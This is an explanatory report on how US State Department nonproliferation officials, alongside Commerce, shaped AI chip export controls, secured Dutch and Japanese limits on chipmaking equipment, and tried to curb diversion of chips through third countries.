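# State Department nonproliferation officials and allied diplomacy on AI chip export controls

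## Which State Department officials work on chip export controls, and what can they do?

Export controls require companies to get a government license before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also used them to keep China from buying the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these rules. The State Department handles part of the related diplomacy, which is needed because the rules work poorly unless other chipmaking countries adopt similar ones.

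Within the State Department, this work falls mainly to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, who oversees a group of bureaus known as "T". One of them was the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN), which dealt primarily with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 it merged into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). Kang (2024), who then headed ISN, explained in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary C.S. Eliot Kang* why the bureau also worked on chips. He told Congress that protecting such technology is "a national security issue, not a trade one," because China deliberately merges its military and commercial research, so US officials can no longer be confident that technology sold to Chinese civilians will stay with civilians.

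### What the rules restrict

BIS issued the first chip rules on October 7, 2022. They require a license to send China chips above a set level of performance, parts for certain supercomputers, or equipment for factories that make advanced chips. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, explained the design at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's January 2024 hearing, *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*. A technology control, such as the one on chips, depends on an item's specifications and covers the whole country. An end-user control denies goods to a particular organization, usually through the Entity List, which then included 787 entities based in China. Representative Brad Sherman pointed out that controls on named firms alone would be easy to get around, since a newly founded front company has no record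 that would justify listing it.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules by making versions for China with slower links between chips, which kept them below the threshold. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test and judged chips by their processing power, both in total and relative to their size. It also required licenses for shipments to third countries where it feared diversion, the rerouting of a controlled good to a forbidden user.

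The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended its controls through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment as the rule requires. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced.

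The United States needs its allies' cooperation to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment effectively. American firms lead in several kinds of machine, but the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography systems, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon sell machines for other steps. If only American firms refuse to sell, Chinese factories can buy much of what they need from these suppliers. Sherman made the general point to Kendler at the hearing that when the United States refuses, "some other company in some other country says yes."

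The United States can control some foreign-made goods without a foreign government's consent. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods that derive from American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment does. A factory in Taiwan that runs on American tools therefore needs a US license to ship a chip above the threshold to China. In October 2022, BIS used this rule for chips and supercomputers but did not extend it to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. For those machines, it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to act, and they agreed to do so in January 2023.

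### Who decides what

BIS issues the regulations, and State helps draft them. Kang testified that ISN worked with BIS and other agencies to develop the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, though he did not say which provisions came from his bureau. State's role in drafting export controls predates the chip rules. In 2009, the department described an ISN office that led work on dual-use controls linked to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. That work included changes to Commerce's regulations, and the office also reviewed applications to export high-performance computers.

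State advises on individual license applications but does not make the final decision. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that State, Defense and Energy each make an independent recommendation to approve an application, deny it or return it without action. The agencies escalate disagreements through a dispute process, and BIS records the result. GAO found this review weaker in practice than on paper. BIS did not give the other agencies ready access to all the relevant information, and their officials complained that it had sometimes removed license conditions after everyone had agreed on them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard provisions, but Commerce still accepted GAO's recommendations.

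The November 2026 rule gives State an even smaller role. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the five that now need licenses "in consultation with the Secretary of State or" the President's national security adviser. Commerce can therefore meet the requirement by consulting only the adviser, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio also became acting national security adviser in 2025. BIS also announced that Commerce would consider import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These are serious threats to make against friendly governments, and Commerce will decide whether to carry them out.

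State has more power over the Entity List. A committee of four departments, Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, decides which names to add and remove, and Kendler told the House that their votes carry equal weight. Adding a name takes a majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so State can block any removal. State can also propose names. ISN nominated Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after American prosecutors indicted it, according to New Paradigms Forum, the website of Christopher Ford, who headed ISN at the time.

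State has a larger role abroad. Kang testified that it "led diplomatic outreach" on the chip rules and that ISN leads American delegations to the four multilateral export control regimes, including Wassenaar. These regimes matter because, as Kendler explained, domestic law in some partner countries may not provide for controls that originate elsewhere. But Russia belongs to Wassenaar, where a single member can block a decision. State has therefore also pursued plurilateral controls, which a small group of like-minded countries agrees on outside the regimes. Little about this work is public, and Kang told the committee that ISN does not discuss some of it outside confidential diplomatic exchanges.

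State can also act on its own by imposing sanctions, denying visas to people who might carry sensitive technology home, and sending demarches, which are formal requests to foreign governments. Under Secretary DiNanno told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that ACN had issued more than 100 demarches to stop shipments that would have helped build illicit missiles, but he gave no figure for chips. He also reported that visa denials on technology grounds more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals.

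### A vote traded for help on fentanyl

Wider diplomatic aims can influence these votes, as one Entity List decision shows. In 2020, Commerce listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, over abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The four departments removed it in November 2023, the month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco.

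The reason was fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many of America's overdose deaths. Chinese companies supply ingredients for it. Kendler testified that the listing had hindered action against narcotics, and Kang said that removing the institute "allowed us to get better cooperation from China." Representative Andy Barr asked whether State had directed BIS to remove it. Kendler answered only that each department has an equal vote. The vote had to be unanimous, so all four departments consented, but neither official said who had proposed the removal or when the departments decided on it.

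It was also unclear what Washington had received. Kang understood that China had stepped up enforcement and issued new rules on fentanyl ingredients. The subcommittee's chair, Young Kim, said that law enforcement in her California county was seeing more fentanyl, not less. Two months was too short a time to judge, and Kang cited a lag, comparing it to the way advanced chips kept appearing in Chinese companies after the United States had controlled their export.

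The institute made no chips, but the same committee votes on Chinese chip companies under the same procedure, so their listings could be bargained over too. State's vote also depends on who inside the department decides it. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025), Schwartz and Wier, both former deputy assistant secretaries in ISN's field, cite the removal of three Indian nuclear entities from the list in the Biden administration's last days. They think the removal damaged nonproliferation standards and that a more powerful T might have prevented it. On their account, regional officials often prevail over nonproliferation specialists. State's equal vote on the committee may therefore not reflect ISN's view.

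### The officials

Bonnie Jenkins was Under Secretary from July 2021 until the Biden administration left office in January 2025. In her most prominent statement on AI, at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, she presented an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration did not deal with chip exports.

The fullest public account of State's work on chips came from Kang, her subordinate at ISN. A career civil servant, he had been the bureau's acting head in 2009, according to that year's State Department organization chart, *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation*. GAO's record of the later vacancy, *Assistant Secretary of State (International Security and Nonproliferation)*, shows that he served as acting head again before the Senate confirmed him, as did his colleague Ann Ganzer. In his 2024 testimony he also announced an AI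 Safety and Security project, a series of workshops with allies on keeping AI from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. He acknowledged that his tools were limited, telling the committee that export controls basically deal with tangible goods, while a venture capital investor can pass on know-how without customs officers seeing it.

Paul Watzlavick became acting Assistant Secretary when the administration changed on January 20, 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Paul Watzlavick*. It is harder to establish who ran T between Jenkins's departure and the following October, because the department's historians suspended updates to their official list of office-holders in January 2024.

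Thomas DiNanno, Under Secretary since October 2025, has a background in nuclear arms control. He led the 2020 talks with Russia on the New START treaty, according to *Thomas G. DiNanno*, a biography from the Estonian defense institute ICDS. Christopher Yeaw, who heads ACN as Assistant Secretary, also has a nuclear background; in 2004 he carried the most valuable items from Libya's secret nuclear weapons program back to the United States. The Senate confirmed him in December 2025 by 53 votes to 43, according to congress.wiki's *PN499-12*. At his hearing the month before, he listed AI and semiconductors among technologies that pose their own "nonproliferation challenge" and called China's military use of civilian technology one of the most complex problems of the time (*Opening Statement of Dr. Christopher Yeaw*, 2025). He promised to use all of the department's national security tools against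 it but didn't name any. Most of the statement was about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

Below these appointees, two ISN offices did much of the work related to chips. ISN created one of them, the Office of Critical Technology Protection, in 2022. Kang called it the "focal point" for policies to keep advanced capabilities from autocratic rivals, and said that it coordinated with a core group of like-minded countries. In a description reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the department says the office works to "deny, delay, and disrupt adversaries."

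The Office of Export Control Cooperation has long used the Export Control and Related Border Security program (EXBS) to help other governments write and enforce export control laws. The 2009 chart lists Yvette Wong as the office's director, but there is little public information about her successors.

Neither bureau was large. ISN had nearly 300 professionals in 14 offices before the merger, according to *Ann Ganzer*, NRC's biography of ISN's principal deputy. Their work ranged from reactor exports to nerve agents. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024.

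### The reorganization of 2025

In July 2025 Rubio merged ISN with the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability to form ACN. He also moved the counterterrorism bureau and the narcotics and law enforcement bureau into T, and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats there. T now had five bureaus, up from three, including the existing Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which handles arms sales. DiNanno put the five bureaus' combined annual budget at $9.1 billion.

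He justifies the merger by arguing that disarmament and nonproliferation are two aspects of the same issue and that the old bureaus were "often at odds with each other." Schwartz and Wier worried about the administration's staff cuts but agreed with much of this. Both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and the division between them was hard to explain to foreigners or even to fellow appointees. Schwartz and Wier also hoped that a bigger T would be harder to ignore. Administrations of both parties had given key negotiations to special envoys outside T, and in fiscal 2024 the Under Secretary's own staff was the smallest among its policy counterparts, half the size of the largest. The two thought money and staff would matter far more than the merger itself.

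Critics expected the department to lose staff. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that current and former officials thought the merger would probably reduce the government's capacity. An Under Secretary with more subjects and one fewer assistant secretary would have less time for each subject, and the department could lose specialists to cuts and retirements and need years to replace them. Kimball also counted four earlier reorganizations of these bureaus since the late 1990s. ISN was created by a 2005 merger of arms control and nonproliferation, which the Obama administration partly undid in 2010. Given this history, the bureaus' formal structure probably doesn't matter very much, and Schwartz and Wier's emphasis on staffing looks right.

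The staffing evidence from the department's technology offices is discouraging. The department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers on July 11, 2025, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which coordinated diplomacy on AI and quantum computing and worked closely with ISN, was due to close. The department had told Congress that its cyber bureau would absorb the office's functions. Instead, Cybersecurity Dive reported, it fired all five of the office's civil servants and split up the cyber bureau. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the envoy's office, told FedScoop that she saw some logic in consolidation but had not expected the AI teams to be cut. The department replied that it had preserved critical functions and that many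 of the offices it closed were outdated or duplicative. These figures don't show how many of ISN's export control specialists left.

The Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the department formally launched in March 2026, now has the main responsibility for AI. Its first head is Anny Vu, previously the chargé d'affaires at the US embassy in Beijing, according to JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. DiNanno described the bureau's task as countering what adversaries do with new technology, including malicious uses of AI. He credited ACN with the separate job of keeping the technology from them, citing its "robust export controls" and its record of preventing the diversion of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of goods.

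That division suggests that EXBS and the Office of Critical Technology Protection both moved to ACN with the rest of ISN, but the department has not clearly said in public which bureau either is now in. The inference is safer for EXBS, because the technology office would fit almost as well in Emerging Threats, whose remit, DiNanno said, includes "the entire tech stack."

DiNanno did not clear this up in March 2026, when he described his five bureaus to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a 21-page prepared statement. The statement did not mention EXBS, the technology office, chips, semiconductors, the Netherlands or Japan. The hearing was mainly about arms control, and much of the work on chips was always confidential, so one statement cannot show that the work has stopped. But Kang had devoted several paragraphs to semiconductors two years earlier, under the same constraints. The most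 likely explanation is that chips have become a lower priority for the Under Secretary, or that other parts of the government now handle more of the subject.

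## How did the Netherlands and Japan come to restrict chipmaking equipment?

In January 2023, less than four months after the United States issued its own rules, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Netherlands' in September. The Dutch government expanded its list of restricted equipment a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended its law to much foreign-made equipment but exempted both allies. Officials from the White House, Commerce and State worked on this diplomacy, and they have said little in public about who did what.

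### Washington moves first

The October 2022 rules covered 11 types of machine that only American companies made, so at first Chinese factories could not buy them elsewhere. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of these product lines because American competition made them unprofitable, but a large Chinese market without American competitors could change that. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the lost machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American companies would then have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, with almost no effect on China's military technology.

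The United States therefore wanted its allies not to fill the gap. It also wanted them to restrict lithography machines, which American companies did not make. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main types, steppers and scanners.

Three weeks after the rules came out, Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary of Commerce who then ran BIS, said that Washington had not secured allied agreement first because national security required it to move when it did (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022, event transcript). He said the allies had known that the rules were coming and that Washington expected them to follow. They had asked the United States to show that it had "skin in the game," and he called the rules a "down payment." According to CSIS, Washington also had reason to hurry because Chinese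 chipmakers were already buying as much equipment as they could in anticipation of controls.

Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that the administration should have coordinated the release of its chip export rules better with allies. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, he said Dutch and Japanese companies had immediately suggested the rules would help their business in China, while American companies said theirs would suffer substantially.

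The best-known reply to this kind of criticism is Thea Kendler's statement that the United States "could not wait." But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* shows that she was defending the October 2023 update, not the original rules. By then both allies had their own controls. She said that BIS preferred to act with allies but would act alone where national security demanded it. Estevez made much the same argument.

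By Estevez's account, Washington consulted the allies before it acted, but went ahead without their agreement. Waiting might have let all three countries' rules start together, as Willems would have liked, but Chinese companies would have kept buying American machines in the meantime. The allies agreed a few months later, which suggests that going ahead without them did little lasting damage.

### The understanding of January 2023

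Some officials preferred to call the January deal an "understanding" because the three governments still had details to settle. None of the governments published it. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of retaliation from China, which has often used trade restrictions to punish other countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that a month later Japan's trade ministry had still made no official announcement about new controls.

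People who knew the terms told CSIS that the allies had accepted both American requests. They would not replace the equipment that American companies could no longer sell, and they would restrict advanced lithography. CSIS had to infer which lithography machines the deal covered. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners for China in 2019, so including them required little new from the Dutch. The oldest machines were useless for advanced chips. That left three generations of deep ultraviolet machine. CSIS predicted that the allies would restrict only the newest, called immersion lithography, which projects the pattern through a film of water, and the later Dutch rules matched that prediction.

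In December 2022 BIS put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on the Entity List, which may have made the deal easier for the Netherlands and Japan to accept. The company was already more than 15 years behind its Dutch and Japanese rivals. With less access to foreign lasers and mirrors, it would find it harder to take over the sales they gave up.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do the job

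Governments normally make such changes through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Once its members agree to control an item, the European Union automatically adds it to the list that binds all EU countries. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) series, Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said she would submit proposals to the Arrangement but warned that there was little chance of consensus with Russia as a member.

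Wassenaar would have been a poor fit even without Russia as a member. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that members can usually add items only once a year and that an addition can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state, and the American rules were aimed at China.

The alternative was plurilateral controls, which each government would adopt under its own law. Kendler had told Congress that some partners' laws might not allow this. But CSIS examined the laws of the main chipmaking allies and found that these governments could generally restrict additional chips and machines on their own authority. The allies' hesitation was therefore not simply a legal problem, though CSIS left open whether it came from weak American diplomacy or from their own lack of political will.

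Many of the same governments had recently coordinated export controls against Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, 39 economies, including Japan and the EU countries, adopted closely aligned controls without waiting for Wassenaar. Kendler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that holding this coalition together took "an enormous amount of effort." In the process, senior officials and working-level staff at export control agencies formed new ties with their foreign counterparts, which they could use to compare how they handled emerging technologies. Kendler named Japan and South Korea as particularly important partners.

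Kang agreed that this cooperation could carry over to China, but he saw limits because some Indo-Pacific countries lacked basic laws on strategic trade, and China was the largest trading partner for many of them. Neither official said that the coalition had led to the January 2023 understanding. The evidence suggests only that it probably helped, since the officials involved had spent much of the previous year aligning their rules on Russia.

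### From an American request to a Dutch license

Until the understanding took effect in Dutch law in September 2023, ASML could ship its Twinscan NXT:2000i, an immersion scanner, to China without a Dutch license.

**The technical threshold.** The Wassenaar list covers scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers (nm). The NXT:2000i uses light of exactly 193 nm, so it escapes. The list also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, which governments calculate with a formula:

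smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is 1.35 for this machine. K is a constant for the difficulty of the printing process. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives a smallest feature of about 50 nm, so the machine again falls outside the controls. The Dutch rule sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nm, well within the range the rule controls.

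That change alone would also have covered older immersion scanners, so the Dutch added a second condition, that the machine be able to align a new pattern with one already on the wafer to within 1.50 nm. This accuracy, known as overlay, matters because factories print the finest circuits in several passes. The condition limited the 2023 rule to ASML's newest immersion models.

The Dutch based their controls on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. An existing Dutch decree gave the trade minister this power, so parliament did not have to pass a new law, as ASML had expected. Other EU countries could adopt the Dutch list too, but Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few of them had the machines it covered. CSIS had guessed that the Dutch would rely on Article 4, which concerns weapons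 of mass destruction, and thought that American officials stressed the link between chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch of this option.

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch national controls on March 8, 2023, and published them on June 30 in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). They took effect on September 1. The controlled items include immersion scanners, machines for three methods of depositing thin layers on a wafer, the protective films used in EUV lithography, and related software and know-how. The ministry expected 24 license applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

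The regulation does not mention China, and the ministry called it "country-neutral" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). ASML confirmed that the regulation covered the NXT:2000i and later models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

To export an NXT:2000i, ASML must now apply through Dutch customs for a license and name the buyer, the final destination and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract. The minister can attach conditions to a license and can revoke it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

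The Dutch government judges each case against three aims adopted in December 2022: preventing undesirable uses, such as military ones, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving the country's technological leadership. The third aim is at least partly economic.

A country-neutral rule can become a restriction on China when the government decides which licenses to grant. Bits&Chips expected the government to refuse licenses for Chinese customers. But as CSIS pointed out, the Netherlands may never publish such a policy, so outsiders may not know how strictly the minister applies the Dutch list.

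### Japan's rules and the cost of delay

In March 2023 Japan's government also announced license requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law, and it began to enforce them in July. Japanese companies are strong in lithography scanners and lead in other equipment, such as the machines that process the light-sensitive coatings on wafers. CSIS cites a Reuters report that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial, whereas the United States does for Chinese companies that want advanced equipment.

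Both allies left several months between announcing their controls and enforcing them. Schreinemacher said companies needed time to adapt, but the delay also gave their Chinese customers time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, but the timing and the origin of the machines suggest that stockpiling accounted for much of it.

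### The second round, in 2024

The Dutch moved much faster the second time. On September 6, 2024, the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, published an extension of the controls, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024), which took effect the next day. It added immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which brought in older and less precise models. The ministry expected only nine applications at first and five a year afterward. Little changed for the NXT:2000i except its code on the list.

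Klever said she had acted for security reasons, because technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier. The day before, the United States had announced its own controls on items including quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. These applied worldwide but exempted countries with similar measures, including Japan and the Netherlands, according to the Taipei Times. CSIS calls this kind of coordination "Wassenaar minus one," with Russia as the missing member.

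Washington was also preparing a much more forceful measure, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines made with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on December 2, created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers specified advanced machines bound for China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The other covers a wider range of equipment but applies only to certain companies on the Entity List, 16 of them by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

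Under both versions, a foreign machine of the listed types can fall under American law if it contains a single chip made with American tools. CSIS observes that effectively every chip in the world is made with such tools. Without an exemption, ASML would have needed an American license as well as a Dutch one to send an NXT:2000i to China.

BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries, most of them European. It chose them because their governments belong to the multilateral regimes and "have the authority to control" the key machines, and it did not require them to have copied the American rules. Unlisted countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, can escape the rule on advanced machines only if they put the same items on their own control lists and review license applications in the same way. The common description of this as an exemption for countries with matching controls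 is therefore only partly right.

The exemption left decisions about Dutch machines with the Dutch minister. It also gave both allies a reason to keep their controls in place, since BIS could take a country off the list. Bloomberg had reported the planned exemptions before Klever announced her extension, so the Dutch government may well have had them in mind. No public evidence shows that it agreed to the extension in exchange for an exemption.

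### Who did the persuading?

Kang testified that State "led diplomatic outreach" on the American rules of 2022 and 2023. That could mean bargaining with the Dutch and Japanese governments or explaining the rules to dozens of governments, and he did not say which.

Estevez gave a more specific account in October 2022, while the talks were still under way. Asked how Washington would get the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, he said that he, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary were "all on the phone." He also mentioned Kendler and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates policy for the president, but named nobody from State. He was a Commerce official speaking off the cuff, so the omission does not prove that State was uninvolved. But Kang also had an interest in crediting his own department, and he told the same hearing that ISN worked "hand-in-glove"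 with the NSC and called BIS an "indispensable partner."

In these accounts, neither man mentioned the US ambassadors, Shefali Razdan Duggal in The Hague and Rahm Emanuel in Tokyo. Embassies routinely deliver requests and report the answers, so both ambassadors were probably involved, but their influence on the outcome is unknown. The Dutch government has not clarified their role. Schreinemacher told parliament only that the Netherlands had held talks with "international partners."

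Much of the dispute was over matters such as how precise a scanner must be before it needs a license, and Commerce's BIS has the engineers who work on such thresholds. This suggests that Commerce had a leading role. Most likely, the White House and Commerce led the bargaining with the Dutch and Japanese, while State handled the wider diplomacy, including Wassenaar and the many governments that were not party to the deal. This conclusion relies heavily on one answer by Estevez, and the release of diplomatic records could change it.

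## How does the State Department try to stop chips being diverted through other countries?

Chip controls can fail in countries that make neither chips nor chipmaking machines, because a distributor there can import American servers legally and then ship them on to China. American law forbids the second shipment, but American officials can't open crates in a foreign port and must rely on the local authorities. The State Department tries to strengthen those authorities mainly through EXBS, its export control assistance program. EXBS is at least 18 years older than the chip rules, and in its early years it dealt mainly with materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

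### How EXBS works

State chooses which countries to help based on their need and the goods that pass through them. According to the White House's *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 budget review, officials considered how weak a country's controls were, whether it was a source or a transit point for sensitive goods, and whether it would fix the problems without American help. They then ranked the gaps in each country's system and assigned an activity to each gap. Researchers at the University of Georgia were to assess every country independently every two years. The Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security approved the final budget, and program managers could recommend withholding money from a government that showed little commitment. State has probably changed some of these procedures since 2004.

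EXBS also helps governments with legislation, because customs officers can normally hold a shipment only if it breaks their own country's law. If that law covers only locally made goods, they can't stop an American server that is passing through. EXBS therefore encourages governments to control re-exports of imported goods, as well as transit and transshipment, the transfer of cargo from one ship or plane to another on its way elsewhere. *Semiconductor Security Academy*, a 2024 State Department grant notice, lists these controls among the program's aims, along with controls on brokers, who arrange sales without handling the goods, and on intangible transfers, such as emailing a chip design. A "catch-all" provision lets a government stop goods that aren't on a control list if it suspects a military or other forbidden use.

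EXBS also helps governments set up authorities to issue licenses, trains border officers and investigators, and makes sure ports have equipment for screening cargo, according to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, a summary from the White House budget office. Licensing officers have to judge whether a buyer has a plausible use for the goods. Customs officers arguably have a harder job, because a server with restricted AI chips can look much like one without them.

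In June 2026 the State Department's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026) offered $5.9 million for tools that might help stop diversion. The winning applicant would build a phone app that frontline officers could use to identify controlled goods, and would train export control authorities to analyze trade data. Such data might show, for example, that a small country is importing far more servers than its data centers could use.

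Companies often see a suspicious order before any official does, so EXBS also teaches them what the rules require. GrantExec's *Impeding MCF Through STCs* describes a 2025 offer of up to $5.9 million for two projects, one for foreign governments and one for companies that develop advanced AI. (MCF is military-civil fusion, China's policy of merging military and commercial research, and STCs are strategic trade controls.)

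### Money and the 2025 aid freeze

EXBS is active in more than 60 countries, according to an undated statement by CRDF Global, a nonprofit that works for the program under contract. Its budget is small for that many countries. One White House budget decision raised the money available to EXBS from $18.6 million to $41.0 million, according to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*. That total may include funds left over from earlier years, so the annual budget may be lower. In 2026 the department advertised four export control projects worth up to $17.8 million in all. One of them, worth $5.4 million according to Grantable's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain*, did not directly concern chips.

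The effect of the 2025 foreign aid freeze on EXBS is unclear. On January 20, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in development aid, and State extended it to most security assistance, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025) explains. Four days after Trump's order, the department suspended new funding and told grant officers to issue stop-work orders on existing awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Department Pauses Almost All Foreign Assistance Funding* (2025). EXBS spends foreign assistance money, so these orders would have covered it unless Secretary Rubio exempted it, as he did some other programs. No public document shows whether he exempted EXBS.

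A separate order against diversity programs may also have disrupted the work. ISN's threat reduction office emailed its grantees telling them to end such activities immediately (Masada, 2025, *Action Request*). That office did not run EXBS, but EXBS had included diversity goals in its 2024 notice for the Semiconductor Security Academy.

The program survived, and by July 3, 2025, the State Department was offering new EXBS money for keeping advanced technology from the Chinese Communist Party. ACN issued the 2026 notices, which confirms that EXBS moved there in the merger.

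### Projects under the CHIPS Act

Congress gave State separate money for semiconductors and telecommunications in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The International Technology Security and Innovation Fund (ITSI Fund) provides $500 million over five years, according to Security Magazine's *Department of State receives funding for semiconductor development* (2023). State's economic bureau runs the "Promote" projects, which help partner countries expand their capacity to assemble, test and package chips, according to a notice reproduced by fundsforNGOs. ISN led the "Protect" projects, which aim to keep chips and chip technology out of the wrong hands. The Promote projects make the Protect projects more necessary, because technology can leak from every new plant.

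Several parts of ISN shared the Protect work. The threat reduction office, for instance, offered grants to teach universities, companies and policymakers how to protect semiconductor technology, according to a State Department notice for fiscal 2024. The office was worried about poor checks on business and research partners and weak physical and computer security.

The Semiconductor Protect Fusion Cell is meant to help diplomats find out who is really behind a purchase. Kang told Congress in January 2024 that ISN was developing it to give front-line State staff access to public data on the chip industry, business registries, and records of military procurement, research funding and investment. By combining these sources, staff might learn from a registry that a trading company in Southeast Asia has a Chinese parent, and from procurement records that the parent supplies the Chinese military.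 State could then warn the local government or propose the company for the Entity List. But a new front company with hidden owners might not appear in such records, and the department does not appear to have publicly credited the tool with stopping any shipment.

State planned only two workshops for the Semiconductor Security Academy, both in the United States, at a cost of up to $1.4 million, less than 0.3 percent of the ITSI Fund. It would invite up to 35 foreign officials to each, with at most five from any country. One workshop, lasting one to two weeks, was for working-level officials. The other, lasting no more than five days, was for department heads, who can change the rules their staff apply.

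Both groups would study trade control laws, the screening of foreign investment, public procurement and outreach to chip companies. The department also wanted sessions on older "legacy" chips and the plants that package them. It planned to invite officials from India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama, and could add other countries.

State expected to select an organization by September 2024 and give it two years to run the academy. The aid freeze therefore came within months of the planned start. No public record shows that either workshop took place.

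### What training cannot change

EXBS can help a government draft a trade control law, though the country's legislature still has to pass it. Commercial ties to China are a harder problem, which training customs officers does not address. A government that stops shipments to China may lose business and risk retaliation, while much of the security benefit goes to the United States.

The department has since tried a narrower approach in the Persian Gulf. Grantable's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion* describes a 2026 project, worth up to $4.0 million, that would in part help the Gulf monarchies meet the conditions attached to American AI licenses. This may work better than a general appeal for stronger export controls, because a government that wants more American chips has a reason to comply. The project would also tighten oversight of Southeast Asian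 free trade zones, which the department regards as a route for Chinese diversion.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS took a more direct approach with its new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

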